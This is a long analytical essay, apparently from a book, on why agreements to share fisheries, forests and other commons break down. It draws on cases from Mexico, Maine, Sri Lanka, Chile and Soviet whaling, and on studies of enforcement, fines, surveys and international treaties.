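News of the recovery spread along the coast, and around the beginning of June 2004 divers from more than 300 kilometres away began fishing at the island. Earlier, when a local buyer had brought in cheap divers from another region, the members advised them to fish where the currents were strong and the water murky, and the divers soon left. The navy and the local fisheries office had also helped to patrol the island on three occasions, as a favour to people they knew. But by 2004 the head of the fisheries office, a local man, had been replaced, and the help stopped. The federal government had never recognised the reserves, so the cooperative had no legal right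 to expel anyone. Members confronted the newcomers at least three times and considered using force, but decided that the legal risk was too great.

The members who had fished most at the island were the first to break the rules. They wanted to take what they could before the outsiders took it all. Within a month the island had lost half its shellfish.

Then the divers who usually worked near the shore began fishing in the coastal reserves, although no outsiders had come there. They knew that their colleagues were making large catches at the island, and they expected the extra supply to lower prices. They also faced little competition in the coastal reserves. Within two months of the outsiders' arrival, every member of the cooperative had fished in a reserve at least once.

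After outsiders started the collapse, members completed it for two different reasons. The island divers could no longer expect to gain from restraint, because the future income it protected was disappearing whatever they did. The coastal divers still had reserves worth protecting. They abandoned restraint mainly because other members had, though the expected fall in prices also gave them a reason to sell quickly.

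When the fishing ban broke down, members stopped following other rules too. Before June 2004, fewer than 10% of members had ever failed to take part in the monitoring, but more than 90% failed to over the next six months. Since nearly everyone had broken a rule, nobody wanted to hold anyone else to account. Shame had been effective because members were friends, but those friendships now made it awkward to criticise anybody. Some leading members stayed away from meetings to avoid particular people, including relatives, and only one of the six meetings between June 2004 and December 2005 had enough members present to make decisions.

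In 2006 the government gave the cooperative the exclusive right to fish for rock scallops in its old grounds, on condition that it followed an approved plan with closed areas and catch limits. The divers began monitoring again, and attendance at meetings rose. This supports Cudney-Bueno and Basurto's view that missing government support was a main cause of the collapse, although they say they cannot measure how much each cause contributed. The concession also brought official quotas, so the right to exclude others may not explain the whole revival.

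### Maine: a boom with little to break

Cudney-Bueno and Basurto call the newcomers "roving bandits", meaning fishers who empty one place and move on to the next. The economist Mancur Olson had written of roving bandits who have no incentive to preserve what they plunder. Berkes, Hughes and colleagues (2006) applied the term to fishing in *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources*, arguing that fishing can deplete stocks faster than regulators can respond. Their examples include sea urchins, whose roe is a delicacy in Japan.

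After Japan's own urchin stocks collapsed in the mid-1970s, its buyers looked further and further away, and they reached the American state of Maine in 1987. Johnson, Wilson and colleagues report in *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons* that Maine's catch rose from 1.4 million pounds in 1987 to about 42 million in 1993, and that by 1994 nearly 3,000 people had licences to dive or drag for urchins. The price per pound in the table is the value of the catch divided by its weight, not adjusted for inflation.

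| Period | Catch (million pounds) | Value ($ million) | Price per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1.4 | 0.24 | $0.17 |
| 1996 | 25.8 | 29 | $1.12 |
| 2000–2004, yearly average | 8.2 | 11 | $1.34 |
| 2005–2009, yearly average | 2.8 | 4.2 | $1.50 |

The price rose more than sixfold in nine years and stayed high as the urchins disappeared. The state was slow to regulate the fishery. It first required a special permit in 1992, set a minimum size in 1993 and stopped issuing new licences in 1994. In 1996, three years after the catch peaked, it created a council of fishers and scientists to advise on management. The state never limited how much the fleet or any one boat could take.

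Maine is a poor example of defection, because newcomers entered legally and licensed fishers could strip a rock ledge of urchins without breaking any catch limit. The price rise did, however, have the effect that Gordon's theory of open access predicts. Johnson and colleagues argue that the rules also covered areas that were too large. Urchins recover ledge by ledge, but the state managed its whole coast as two zones. A diver who left some urchins to fatten could not stop the next licensed diver from taking them.

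### Yucatán: selling the paperwork

In Yucatán, on the other side of Mexico from Puerto Peñasco, most boats ignored the catch limit for sea cucumbers. Demand from Asia had set off a rush for them in 2010. Pedroza-Gutiérrez and López-Rocha (2021), in *Ungovernable systems*, checked 665 fishing trips at the port of Sisal between 2010 and 2012 and found that the catch exceeded the 250-kilogram limit on 72% of them. They also found that in 2012 six boats were fishing without a permit for every boat that had one.

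Fishers had a strong incentive to overfish. *Bioeconomic modeling for a small-scale sea cucumber fishery in Yucatan, Mexico* estimates that in April 2013 an average trip for sea cucumbers made a profit of $526, compared with about $85 for other species. In the best spots a boat could catch 634 kilograms, two and a half times the earlier limit. In one patch, the density of sea cucumbers fell by more than two-thirds between April and August of that year. The government suspended the fishery in 2019.

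If six boats out of seven had no permit, every catch over the limit could in principle have come from an outsider, so the 72% figure doesn't show that 72% of members defected because it paid so well. The fishers Pedroza-Gutiérrez and López-Rocha interviewed blamed newcomers for most of the illegal fishing, and buyers had brought in divers from other states. But local fishers had an obvious reason to blame outsiders, and the interviews also show that members were deeply involved.

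Only cooperatives could get permits, so only they had the documents that made a catch legal. Buyers stored illegal sea cucumbers year-round. When the season opened, they bid for the cooperatives' catch and for the paperwork, which they used to pass off the stored animals as a new, legal catch. Some police officers took bribes to let shipments through, and some exporters labelled sea cucumbers as another species. Some cooperatives existed only on paper so that a private owner could get a permit.

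This took a good deal of cooperation. *Collective Action in Commons* (Autto, 2014) analyses a simpler form, in which two fishers agree not to report each other's excess catches. The pact benefits both if each gains more from overfishing than he loses from the other's, but neither would want the whole village to join. It can also begin tacitly, when one fisher sees another cheat, keeps quiet, and realises that the other is now in no position to report him.

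In Autto's simulations, heavier punishment reduced cheating by individuals. But where people worked in small, separate clusters, some then began to collude, because the only people close enough to punish them easily were part of the pact. These are preliminary results from a model, and Autto did not test them on a real fishery. They suggest why it was hard for farmers on the canals of Valencia to collude, because the next farmer in line would have had to give up his own water to keep quiet.

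### Mawelle: too many nets

Ostrom also examined failures, among them the fishing village of Mawelle in Sri Lanka, which the anthropologist Paul Alexander studied in the early 1970s. The fishers used nets half a mile long, each of which took at least eight men to haul in. The beach had room for only two nets at a time, so the fishers had agreed on a sequence that gave every net a turn at the best place and the best hour. Violence was common in the village, with three murders during Alexander's stay, but he never saw a dispute about whose turn it was.

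The rotation shared out the fish, but it didn't limit the number of nets. Each net had eight owners, so 20 nets made 160 shares. If two sons split an inherited share, each would receive 1/320 of the catch. If one kept the share and the other joined seven other men in building a new net, each son would receive 1/168. Nearly every family with several sons had a reason to add a net, at the expense of the other owners.

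A 1933 law limited the nets to those already in use, and officials registered 32. Then a new road and an ice factory made it possible to sell fresh fish to distant markets, and prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941. By 1945 there were 71 nets. Fishers petitioned the government to enforce the limit and in 1946 finally got it set at 77. This slowed the increase until the 1960s, when two rival factions used their political connections to register 24 more.

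The other fishers resisted by restarting the rotation before the new nets could have a turn. The new nets came after number 84 in the sequence, so the owners of net 84 held it back and launched net 1 instead. This worked twice. In 1966 the newcomers launched their first net anyway, the crews fought at sea, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. In 1971 the village had about 100 nets, and the average net went out seven times that year.

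Outsiders were only part of the problem. Many of the early nets belonged to sons and sons-in-law of fishing families, and later ones to investors who hired labourers. Once an official had registered a net, its owners could use it legally. Ostrom blames the state for taking away the fishers' power to enforce a limit of their own. The fishers' petitions and the trick with net 84 support her view, but the village was also divided. Its three largest shareholders had opposed a limit before 1946, so the fishers might have failed to agree on one even if the government had left them alone.

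### From a valuable resource to a broken rule

In Puerto Peñasco, Yucatán and Mawelle, the resource first became more valuable because the stock recovered or demand rose. More people then came to use it, and the members could not keep them out because officials gave no support or helped the newcomers. If members held back, most of the benefit now went to others. In Puerto Peñasco, where the record is detailed enough to follow individual groups, the members most exposed to the newcomers broke the rules first, the rest copied them, and then people stopped holding one another to account. The higher profit from cheating started the breakdown, but much of the damage came from the arrival of people the members could not exclude.

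An agreement can survive a sudden temptation to break it. During a drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, the temptation to break open the dikes and steal water was so strong that the villagers did not trust even their guards. All the adult men went out every night and watched one another until the emergency was over.

Yamanoka, another Japanese village, fits the sequence even less well. The political scientist Margaret McKean found that during the depression of the 1930s almost everyone there broke the rules of the common forest, and almost everyone knew it. Villagers crept out at night, cut trees that were too large and used forbidden tools. Inspectors saw them and said nothing. The forest survived, although models in which each breach provokes another predict that it would be destroyed.

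According to McKean, the villagers stole only out of desperation and tried to limit what they took, while the inspectors felt sorry for them and believed the hard times would pass. The forest may also have been able to withstand a few years of extra cutting. But the villagers knew why their neighbours were stealing, so they had less reason to see a breach as a sign that the agreement was over. The divers of Puerto Peñasco understood one another's reasons too, but they could not expect the outsiders to leave before the scallops were gone.

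## Comparisons across many commons and surveys of rule-breakers

To find out how often villages with Törbel's rules fail, researchers need the same facts about many commons, including those in poor condition. In forestry, most of these facts come from the International Forestry Resources and Institutions programme, founded in 1992. Its teams use the same questionnaires in every country to record who uses a forest, what the rules are, who enforces them and how the trees are doing. The data do not show who cut which tree, so researchers can only infer defection from the state of the forest. In surveys, researchers can ask people directly about rule-breaking, but people may lie.

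### Forests with and without enforcement

In a conference paper that preceded their 2005 article *Local Enforcement and Better Forests*, Gibson, Williams and Ostrom used the programme's data to argue that a group must regularly monitor compliance with its rules and punish offenders for its forest to do well, whatever the group's other strengths. Teams had asked each group how often it enforced its rules (never, occasionally, seasonally or all year round) and whether the forest's condition had improved or worsened. Forests were in the better category for 30 of the 50 groups that enforced their rules regularly, compared with 25 of the 88 that did not.

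The table breaks this comparison down by social capital, which here means how much the members do together in the forest. It also separately compares groups by formal organisation (whether the group has meetings and officials) and by how much the members depend on the forest. The number of groups varies because some data were missing.

| Type of group | Better forests, regular enforcement | Better forests, little enforcement |
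|---|---|---|
| Low social capital | 16 of 26 (62%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| High social capital | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |
| No formal organisation | 5 of 12 (42%) | 11 of 67 (16%) |
| Formal organisation | 30 of 46 (65%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| Low dependence on the forest | 17 of 26 (65%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| High dependence on the forest | 17 of 29 (59%) | 17 of 61 (28%) |

Groups whose members did a lot together had no better forests than other groups unless they also enforced their rules. But 25 groups did well with little enforcement, so it cannot be strictly necessary. Perhaps few people wanted to cut more in those forests than the rules allowed. Among formally organised groups, the difference between 65% and 56% could easily be due to chance. Gibson and colleagues also put all the factors into one regression, for which data were available for only 71 groups. No factor was statistically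 significant, though enforcement came closest (p = 0.13).

*Forest commons and local enforcement* (Chhatre and Agrawal, 2008) analysed 152 forests in nine countries. According to users, guards and forestry specialists, 47% of the forests had degraded over the previous five years, 37% had regrown and 15% had not changed. The paper's model estimated the probability of each outcome from the level of enforcement, scored from 0 to 5, and several features of the forest and its users. It classified nearly 70% of the forests correctly, compared with the 47% that would result from guessing "degraded" every time.

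Enforcement made a large difference in these estimates. Where people took much of their firewood from the forest, the probability of regrowth was over 60% with strong enforcement and under 20% with none. Enforcement also seemed to work better where users planted saplings and cleared dead wood together. With a medium level of enforcement, forests where users did this work had a better than even chance of regrowing, compared with 25% for other forests. Large forests were more likely to degrade, probably because a small group can't watch thousands of hectares. The number of users had surprisingly little effect.

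Chhatre and Agrawal also looked at the forest's commercial value, a rough measure of the temptation to break the rules. Without enforcement, more valuable forests were less likely to regrow. With strong enforcement, the probability of regrowth rose with the forest's value and fell only among the most valuable forests. This fits the theory that a valuable resource gives users more reason both to cheat and to pay for guards. But the study compares different forests at one time, and a group that has guarded valuable timber for decades may still be unprepared for a sudden rise in its price.

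One weakness is that the scale measured how *successful* enforcement was, and an observer who sees a thriving forest may well conclude from this that the guards are doing a good job.

Andersson, Benavides and León studied 200 rural communities in Bolivia in *Institutional diversity and local forest governance* (2014). Forests were in better condition where local users did more of the rule-making, monitoring and punishing themselves. The researchers also tested whether several different arrangements can sustain a forest, and their results broadly supported the idea. That would help explain why some groups in the table did well with little enforcement.

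### Fisheries and their leaders

Enforcement looks less important in the best-known comparison of fisheries. Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo (2011), in *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries*, examined 130 co-managed fisheries, in which fishers share responsibility with the government. They scored each on its ecological, economic and social results. Strong leadership was the best predictor of success, followed by quotas for individuals or communities, social cohesion and protected areas. Enforcement mechanisms ranked lower. Fisheries did best when they had at least eight of the features the researchers looked for.

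However, leadership and enforcement are hard to separate. A researcher could have counted the older divers who accused poachers in Puerto Peñasco as leaders or as enforcers. Quotas also achieve little if nobody checks the catch. And people tend to credit the leader when a fishery prospers, even if it did so because the fish had a few good breeding years.

### Healthy forests may attract guards

Of the 55 groups with better forests in Gibson and colleagues' data, 30 enforced their rules regularly, compared with 20 of the 83 groups with worse forests. Enforcement may have improved the forests, but the condition of the forests may equally have affected enforcement, because a village has more reason to patrol good timber than a hillside of stumps. The figures could be exactly the same if enforcement did nothing and groups stopped guarding forests that were in decline.

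The bias could also run the other way. Some villages start patrols only after they notice trees disappearing. Guards would then be common in damaged forests, and enforcement would look less useful than it is.

Gibson and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that researchers will have to return to the same forests to see which came first. Chhatre and Agrawal's measure of change over five years helps a little, because a forest that has always been lush doesn't count as regrowing. But a group may have stopped patrolling during those five years because the forest was declining. The randomized trials of community monitoring are better evidence. Use of the resource fell modestly on average in those trials, which suggests that enforcement causes some of the association in the forest data. We can't use them to estimate how much, because they did not test sanctions.

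Enforcement and healthy forests may also both result from users making their own rules. *Drivers of compliance monitoring in forest commons* compared 15 possible reasons why 177 forest user groups did or did not monitor compliance. Groups were most likely to monitor when local users had made the rules. People who write their own rules may be more willing both to follow them and to check that others do. In that case, hiring guards to enforce rules that users did not choose would achieve less than the link between enforcement and healthy forests suggests. In the student experiments, fines imposed without a vote reduced cooperation.

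### Tests of the design principles

Only two of Ostrom's eight design principles concern enforcement. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) assessed all eight in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, using 91 studies published after her book. They scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. The nine theoretical papers averaged 2.33, while the 82 empirical studies averaged about 3.9. Cox and colleagues concluded that much of the criticism of the principles was abstract rather than empirical.

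They then coded 77 individual cases. A case supported a principle if the commons had that feature and succeeded, or lacked it and failed. For instance, in 31 cases the community had clear rules about who belonged and also managed its resource successfully. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones, though at a ratio of two to one, a third of the cases still contradict the principle. The association was statistically significant at the 5% level for all except the eighth principle, on layers of organisation, which was significant at the 10% level.

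The sample may have favoured the principles, because Cox and colleagues searched a special collection at the Indiana University workshop where Ostrom worked, as well as academic databases. All three reviewers were also at that university, and researchers who admire the principles may notice them more readily in a thriving village. As a precaution, two people scored each study, and the lower score counted when they disagreed. Studies that never mentioned the principles also supported them about as strongly as studies that set out to test them, so the support probably didn't come only from admirers.

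A more serious difficulty is that most cases lacked information on some of the principles, so Cox and colleagues had to test them one at a time. If villages with clear boundaries usually have monitors too, boundaries will appear to help even if only the monitors matter.

In 2016 Jacopo Baggio and colleagues examined how the eight principles combined in 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Clear rules about who could use the resource mattered more when the resource moved, as fish do, and monitoring mattered more when it did not. In all three settings, success depended on rules that suited local conditions and on a fair balance between what users put in and what they took out. A village that copied all eight principles from a successful neighbour could therefore still end up with rules that did not suit its own conditions.

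More recent work gives outside help a larger role. *Achieving long-term success in irrigation commons* found that support from governments or charities was among the factors most strongly associated with how well an irrigation system performed and whether it lasted. The seventh principle requires only that governments leave users free to make their own rules, but the divers of Puerto Peñasco, who had that freedom, also needed a patrol boat.

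In the irrigation study, systems were also more likely to last when their users thought the rules were fair, and less likely to succeed when the gap between rich and poor members was wide. Farmers at the far end of the canal tended to get a fairer supply of water in systems that had penalties and frequently used ways of settling disputes. Enforcement helped too, possibly because even a well-designed rule is useless if members can ignore it.

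*Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* describes two psychological theories of why such features affect people's willingness to cooperate. In one, users' greed competes with their wish to use the resource efficiently and share it fairly. In the other, cooperation becomes the rational choice when people regard the institution as legitimate and feel close to the rest of the group. Both imply that fair rules can reduce defection without reducing the profit from it.

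### Too many explanations

Agrawal (2002), in *Common Resources and Institutional Sustainability*, counted perhaps 35 factors that researchers had called critical to a lasting commons. Robert Wade had named 14 of them after studying irrigation in 31 villages in South India. If each of the 35 factors were either present or absent, there would be more than 34 billion combinations. Even ten factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far more than the number of forests in Chhatre and Agrawal's sample.

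A researcher with 152 forests therefore has to leave out most of the factors, and one of the omitted factors could have caused the result. A road, for example, makes it easier to sell stolen timber and harder to keep strangers away. A researcher who ignores roads may credit enforcement for a forest that survived because trucks couldn't reach it. Agrawal concluded that many findings probably applied mainly to the commons researchers had happened to study.

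Gibson and colleagues suggest that many of the factors on such lists matter because they make enforcement easier. For instance, villagers with similar backgrounds may find it easier to agree on a punishment, but a more varied village could make enforcement just as easy by hiring a good guard. If they are right, researchers can test a few mechanisms instead of every possible combination of factors. They would still have to show that similar backgrounds have no separate effect, and 71 groups are too few for a regression to establish this.

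Chhatre and Agrawal showed that factors can also change one another's effects, as when enforcement changed the effect of a forest's commercial value. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether valuable forests do better or worse. Such interactions also worsen the shortage of cases, because researchers who include them must estimate more effects from the same 152 forests.

### Problems that are not commons dilemmas

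Researchers often apply Ostrom's design principles to problems very different from those she studied. Yoder, Wagner and colleagues, who say they have done this themselves, write in *The Promise of Collective Action for Large-Scale Commons Dilemmas* (2022) that the principles suit a fairly stable group of people who depend on the same resource for their living and can all see what happens if they fail to cooperate.

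Farmers profit from heavy use of fertiliser, while most of the damage from the pollution falls on people downstream. Unlike a farmer on the lake in the first section, who would lose fish if everyone cheated, a farmer upstream may lose nothing. The nitrogen and phosphorus seep into rivers from thousands of fields, so it is hard to tell how much came from any one farm. After farmers change their methods, it may take 25 years to detect an improvement in the water.

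In this setting, the threat to abandon an agreement deters nobody, and mutual monitoring is nearly impossible. Yoder and colleagues object that researchers then tend to conclude that collective action cannot work, when they have only shown that one form of it doesn't fit. They recommend asking how people could come to see the problem as important, how to persuade enough of them to take part, and what would make them comply over time. Their paper implies that the list of eight principles is a poor test of whether people share a commons in the first place, though it doesn't show that the principles fail for fisheries and forests.

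### Asking people about their own breaches

Fishers who break the rules have good reasons not to tell an interviewer. Some are ashamed, and the interviewer might report them, the neighbours might find out, or the government might respond with stricter limits.

In 2011, Slater, Mgaya and Stead interviewed 299 heads of households in three Tanzanian coastal villages where rules banned explosives and fine nets, among other things. Their paper, *Perceptions of Rule-Breaking Related to Marine Ecosystem Health* (2014), reports how many people the interviewees thought broke the rules, a less awkward question than whether they broke them themselves. Even so, 77 could not or would not answer. Of the 222 who did, 15% said most people broke the rules, 32% said some, 41% said very few and 13% said nobody.

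The 77 people who did not answer make a large difference to the result. The 103 people who said that some or most people broke the rules were 46% of those who answered but only 34% of everyone interviewed. If all 77 had privately agreed with them, the share of everyone interviewed would be 60%.

Randomized response, a survey method the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects people who answer questions about themselves. In a common version, each fisher secretly rolls a die before answering a question such as "Did you exceed your quota last year?" A fisher who rolls a one must say yes, one who rolls a six must say no, and everyone else answers truthfully. The interviewer never sees the die, so a fisher who says yes may simply have rolled a one.

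Suppose that 300 fishers take part and 110 say yes. About 50 will have rolled a one and another 50 a six, which leaves about 200 who answered truthfully. Subtracting the 50 who rolled a one from the 110 leaves 60 truthful yeses, so an estimated 30% of fishers exceeded their quota. Nobody can tell which fishers these were, and nearly a third of those who said yes had kept to the quota.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 300 fishers and honest answers, a direct question would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, while the die gives about 8. To match the direct question's precision, the researchers would need to survey roughly two and a half times as many people.

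Some fishers also don't follow the instructions. A fisher who hasn't broken the rule may roll a one and still refuse to say yes because it feels like a confession. If 20 of the 50 refuse, only 90 people say yes, and the estimate falls from 30% to 20%. In 2005 Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues reviewed studies in which researchers already knew who had done what they were being asked about. About 38% of those people still denied it under randomized response, compared with 42% in face-to-face interviews. The method seems to help, but its results are better read as minimum estimates.

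### Poaching with permission

In Chile, the government gives associations of fishers exclusive rights to stretches of the seabed, where they harvest a valuable sea snail called the loco under official limits. In 2018 Rodrigo Oyanedel and colleagues used randomized response to estimate how many divers took locos illegally and how many locos they took. They estimated that 70% to 86% of the total catch was illegal.

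Oyanedel and colleagues found evidence that some associations had authorised their own members to poach inside their territories, even though exclusive rights are supposed to remove the temptation to take a snail before somebody else does. A diver who poaches with this permission breaks the government's limit, and the association breaks its agreement with the state, but it would be misleading to count the catch as cheating the other members.

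Official statistics can hide this for years because they record only the legal catch. A scientist who relied on them could estimate the total catch at a third or less of its true size. The researchers called for more government support in enforcing the fishers' rights, and for rules that bring the associations' aims closer to the state's.

### Detection, neighbours and fairness

K. Kuperan and Jon Sutinen surveyed Malaysian fishers about a rule that barred them from certain inshore waters. In *Blue Water Crime* (1998), they tested a theory that fishers weigh the profit from breaking a rule against the risk of punishment, but also respond to their own moral standards, social pressure and whether they see the rule as legitimate. The results supported this theory over one based on profit and punishment alone. In 2000, Aaron Hatcher and colleagues similarly found that British fishers' moral views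 and the attitudes of the people around them helped explain who complied with catch quotas.

These findings broadly agree with the comparisons of forests and irrigation systems. Regularly monitored forests tend to be in better condition, and fishers respond to the risk of being caught. Irrigation systems last longer where farmers think the rules are fair, and fishers are more likely to obey rules they consider legitimate. This agreement is encouraging because the two kinds of research have different weaknesses. Fishers may make excuses when surveyed about breaking rules, but that doesn't affect measurements of a forest's condition.

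The surveys have a problem similar to the one with forest guards. Someone who has exceeded a quota has a reason to call it unfair afterwards, and to claim that everyone else exceeds it too. In Tanzania, people who thought the sea was in worse health also reported more rule-breaking. Perhaps they had seen breaches damage the sea, or perhaps they saw fewer fish and assumed that somebody was cheating. Migrants also reported more rule-breaking than people born in the village. They may have been more willing to talk about it, or quicker to suspect their neighbours.

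Moral views about fishing also depend on what the fish are for. The sociologist Stig Gezelius found that people in a Newfoundland fishing community tolerated illegal fishing for food but condemned it when it was done for money. Slater and colleagues mention a study by Jager and others in which fishers who worried about depletion were less accepting of illegal fishing for food, but this concern did not extend to the species they sold. People may therefore support a rule in general but make an exception where following it would hurt them most.

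### How much the size of the fine matters

Forest users and fishers seem to respond very differently to small penalties. According to Forests News' *Institutions should facilitate local forest governance*, Ostrom had previously studied cities, where penalties are high because offenders are unlikely to be caught. She was surprised that forest users relied more on disapproval than on heavy penalties, and that this worked. But economists who study commercial fishing often conclude that fines are far too low.

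Whether breaking a rule is profitable depends on the chance of detection, which Sutinen and Kuperan in 1999 put at below 1% for most fishing violations. If a breach earns $500 and the chance of a fine is 1%, the fine would have to be $50,000 to cancel out the gain. If neighbours catch four breaches out of five, a fine of $625 is enough. In 2006 Rashid Sumaila and colleagues examined cases of vessels caught fishing illegally and found that, even assuming a one in five chance of being caught, fines would have had to be 24 times higher to match the expected gains.

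These vessels were often roving outsiders of the kind that local agreements try to keep away, so the result is weak evidence about members. Dennis King and Sutinen (2010) studied licensed fishers in the groundfish fishery of the north-eastern United States, which catches cod, haddock and similar species. They estimated that the gains from breaking the rules were nearly five times the expected penalties. Under the simple theory, almost everyone should have cheated, but the people they surveyed put the illegal share of the catch at between 12% and 24%.

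So most of the catch was legal, even though cheating was profitable. But the illegal share had nearly doubled in two decades, and King and Sutinen thought that moral obligation and peer pressure were weakening. Fines that are too low may do little harm while most fishers feel bound by the rules, but much more harm once that feeling fades.

Raising fines is not necessarily the best response. In a 1991 study, William Furlong found that Canadian fishers were more sensitive to the chance of detection than to the size of the penalty. Slater and colleagues report that harsh punishments and complicated laws can make fishers resentful and lead to more violations. Courts may also hesitate to impose a $50,000 fine for a $500 breach, in which case the threat has little effect.

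The forest data cannot settle the disagreement, because Gibson and colleagues recorded how regularly groups enforced their rules, not how much offenders paid. Much of the disagreement disappears if small fines work only where offenders are likely to be caught by someone whose opinion matters to them. A villager with a stolen log has to carry it past the neighbours, whereas a trawler crew can throw illegal fish overboard before the inspector arrives and may never meet the people whose catch it has reduced.

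## Agreements between states: whales and mackerel

A government can fine a fisher who exceeds a quota, but no higher authority can fine a government. A state can stay out of a treaty or leave it after giving notice. Under some treaties it can also exempt itself from a single rule by objecting to it. Its negotiators answer to ministries, ports and fishing companies at home, some of which may gain from a breach even if the country as a whole loses. An agreement may also have so few members that one of them can ruin the stock for everyone.

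### Treaties that enforce themselves

The economist Scott Barrett asked how much states can achieve when nobody can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it. Such a treaty will last only if each member does better inside it than outside, given how the others would respond to its leaving. Economists call a treaty that meets this condition self-enforcing.

Suppose ten identical countries share a stock of fish. Each unit of catch that a country gives up is worth 1 to every country, including itself, and giving up q units costs it q²/2. A country acting alone gives up one unit, so without a treaty each earns 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If all ten sign a treaty and do what is best for the group, each gives up 10 units and earns 100 − 50 = 50.

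Now one country leaves and goes back to giving up one unit. The other nine no longer take its interests into account, so they give up 9 units each. The country that left earns 82 − 0.5 = 81.5, far more than the 50 it earned as a member. Members keep gaining by leaving until only three remain. Each of the three earns 11.5, the same as it would earn by leaving, while the seven outsiders earn 15.5 each. This treaty achieves about 12% of the possible gain. With five countries, three members would achieve 45% of it, and with a hundred countries about 0.1%.

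Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two different models and similarly concluded that treaties do little better than no cooperation when many countries share a resource. One model is a repeated game like the one the fishing crews played, except that members must still want to carry out their threats after a chance to renegotiate.

Countries can avoid this by agreeing to smaller cuts. If the treaty required each of the ten to give up 2 units, a country that left while the others kept to it would gain 0.5, compared with 40.5 if the treaty required 10 units. A mild sanction might therefore hold all ten to a small cut but not to a large one, which is why broad membership and deep cuts are hard to combine. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. Trade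 restrictions could do this, but he warns that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

In this example, every country can see who has left. A state that wants the benefits of leaving without the consequences can remain a member and lie about its catch.

### What the Soviet fleets caught

In 1946, 15 nations signed a convention to regulate whaling. They created the International Whaling Commission, which set catch limits, seasons and minimum lengths, and banned the hunting of some species. A member that objected to a decision within 90 days was free to ignore it. The Soviet Union often used this right, but from 1948 it also secretly broke rules it had not objected to. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2014), in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, reconstructed this history from declassified industry reports and interviews with former whalers and scientists.

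| Soviet catch | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback whales, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue whales, Antarctic | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Sperm whales, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin whales, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Right whales, North Pacific | 11 | 681 |
| Sperm whales, North Pacific | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| All species, both oceans | 355,383 | 532,513 |

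About one whale in three went unreported. In the two seasons between 1959 and 1961, two fleets killed some 25,000 humpbacks in the Antarctic. The commission had once limited all nations together to 1,250 a season. Shore stations in Australia and New Zealand closed because too few whales were left.

The fleets reported more fin whales than they killed. They may have added these legal catches to account for products from illegal ones, but Ivashchenko and Clapham consider the reason unclear.

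False details in catch reports also misled the commission about which whales needed protection. In the North Pacific, Soviet crews killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males. To spread the hunting more evenly between the sexes, it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 metres to 9.2. This encouraged whalers to kill more of the smaller females, which were already severely depleted.

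### Production targets

Production targets seem to explain these catches better than a high price for whale oil does. State planners set the targets without regard to how many whales were left. Crews that met their target received a bonus of 25% to 60% of their salary, and those that failed risked losing unusually well-paid jobs. The planners often turned one year's result into the next year's target, so a successful season made the following one harder.

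In 1966 the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet killed 6,006 whales, 73% of them in violation of the rules, and still missed its target. Two years later, inspectors on the same fleet received two telegrams at once, an objection to the killing of undersized whales and a suggestion to add 12,000 tonnes to the production target. The fleet caught nothing for three days after its captains received strict warnings, but it later went back to killing undersized whales.

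Internal reports suggest that the Soviet Union's big new whaling fleets were "profitable" by Soviet accounting until the end of the 1960s. The historians Tønnessen and Johnsen calculated that producing whale oil cost the Soviet Union 2.4 times as much as buying it. Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* likewise contrasts the slaughter with the profit-driven whaling of Norway and Japan. But Ivashchenko and Clapham reject the calculation because it relies on falsified catch figures and applies European prices to a subsidised state industry.

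Crews' and managers' bonuses and jobs depended on meeting their targets, whatever the oil was worth. Cheaper oil would have done little to reduce their temptation unless the planners also lowered those targets. The model of ten countries leaves this out because it treats each country as a single decision-maker weighing its own gains and losses.

When Soviet whalers asked questions, officials told them that every other country was cheating too, and that capitalists would kill any whale the Soviet fleets spared. Conditional cooperators might accept this excuse. It was partly true, because Japanese whalers had also falsified catch data, though on a smaller scale as far as anyone knows.

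### Suspicion without proof

In 1962 the five main whaling countries agreed to divide the Antarctic catch, with 20% going to the Soviet Union. The next season, Soviet fleets took almost 34%. Two fleets could easily have caught the Soviet share, but by then the Soviet Union had four in the Antarctic. Others may have attributed the extra fleets to the oddities of a planned economy.

There were other clues. In the early 1960s three independent scientists assessed the Antarctic stocks for the commission. Other nations' figures showed whales becoming smaller and harder to find, but the Soviet figures showed no consistent pattern, and the scientists left most of them out. When the humpbacks off eastern Australia collapsed, large illegal catches were the only plausible explanation. Soviet fleets also returned two tags that researchers had fired into humpbacks, but reported finding one in a sperm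 whale and the other in a fin whale.

Nobody made a formal accusation. The convention required members to report their own violations but gave them no way to report anyone else's, and the whaling countries resisted changing this. Norwegian whalers complained among themselves in 1960 that the Soviet Union supported strict limits only because it did not keep to them. They did not raise this at the commission because they feared the Soviet Union would leave, so its right to withdraw helped keep its cheating from being exposed.

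Accusing an outsider was safer than accusing another member. In the 1950s the Japanese delegation presented documents showing that the *Olympic Challenger*, a factory ship owned by the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, had caught whales at forbidden times and places. The company that ran the ship was from Uruguay, which had not joined the commission.

### The observers of 1972

In 1954, Norway proposed putting international observers on whaling ships. According to a secret Soviet report of 1961, Soviet fleets killed 60% of their Antarctic whales in violation of the rules, and would have to give up all of these catches if observers came.

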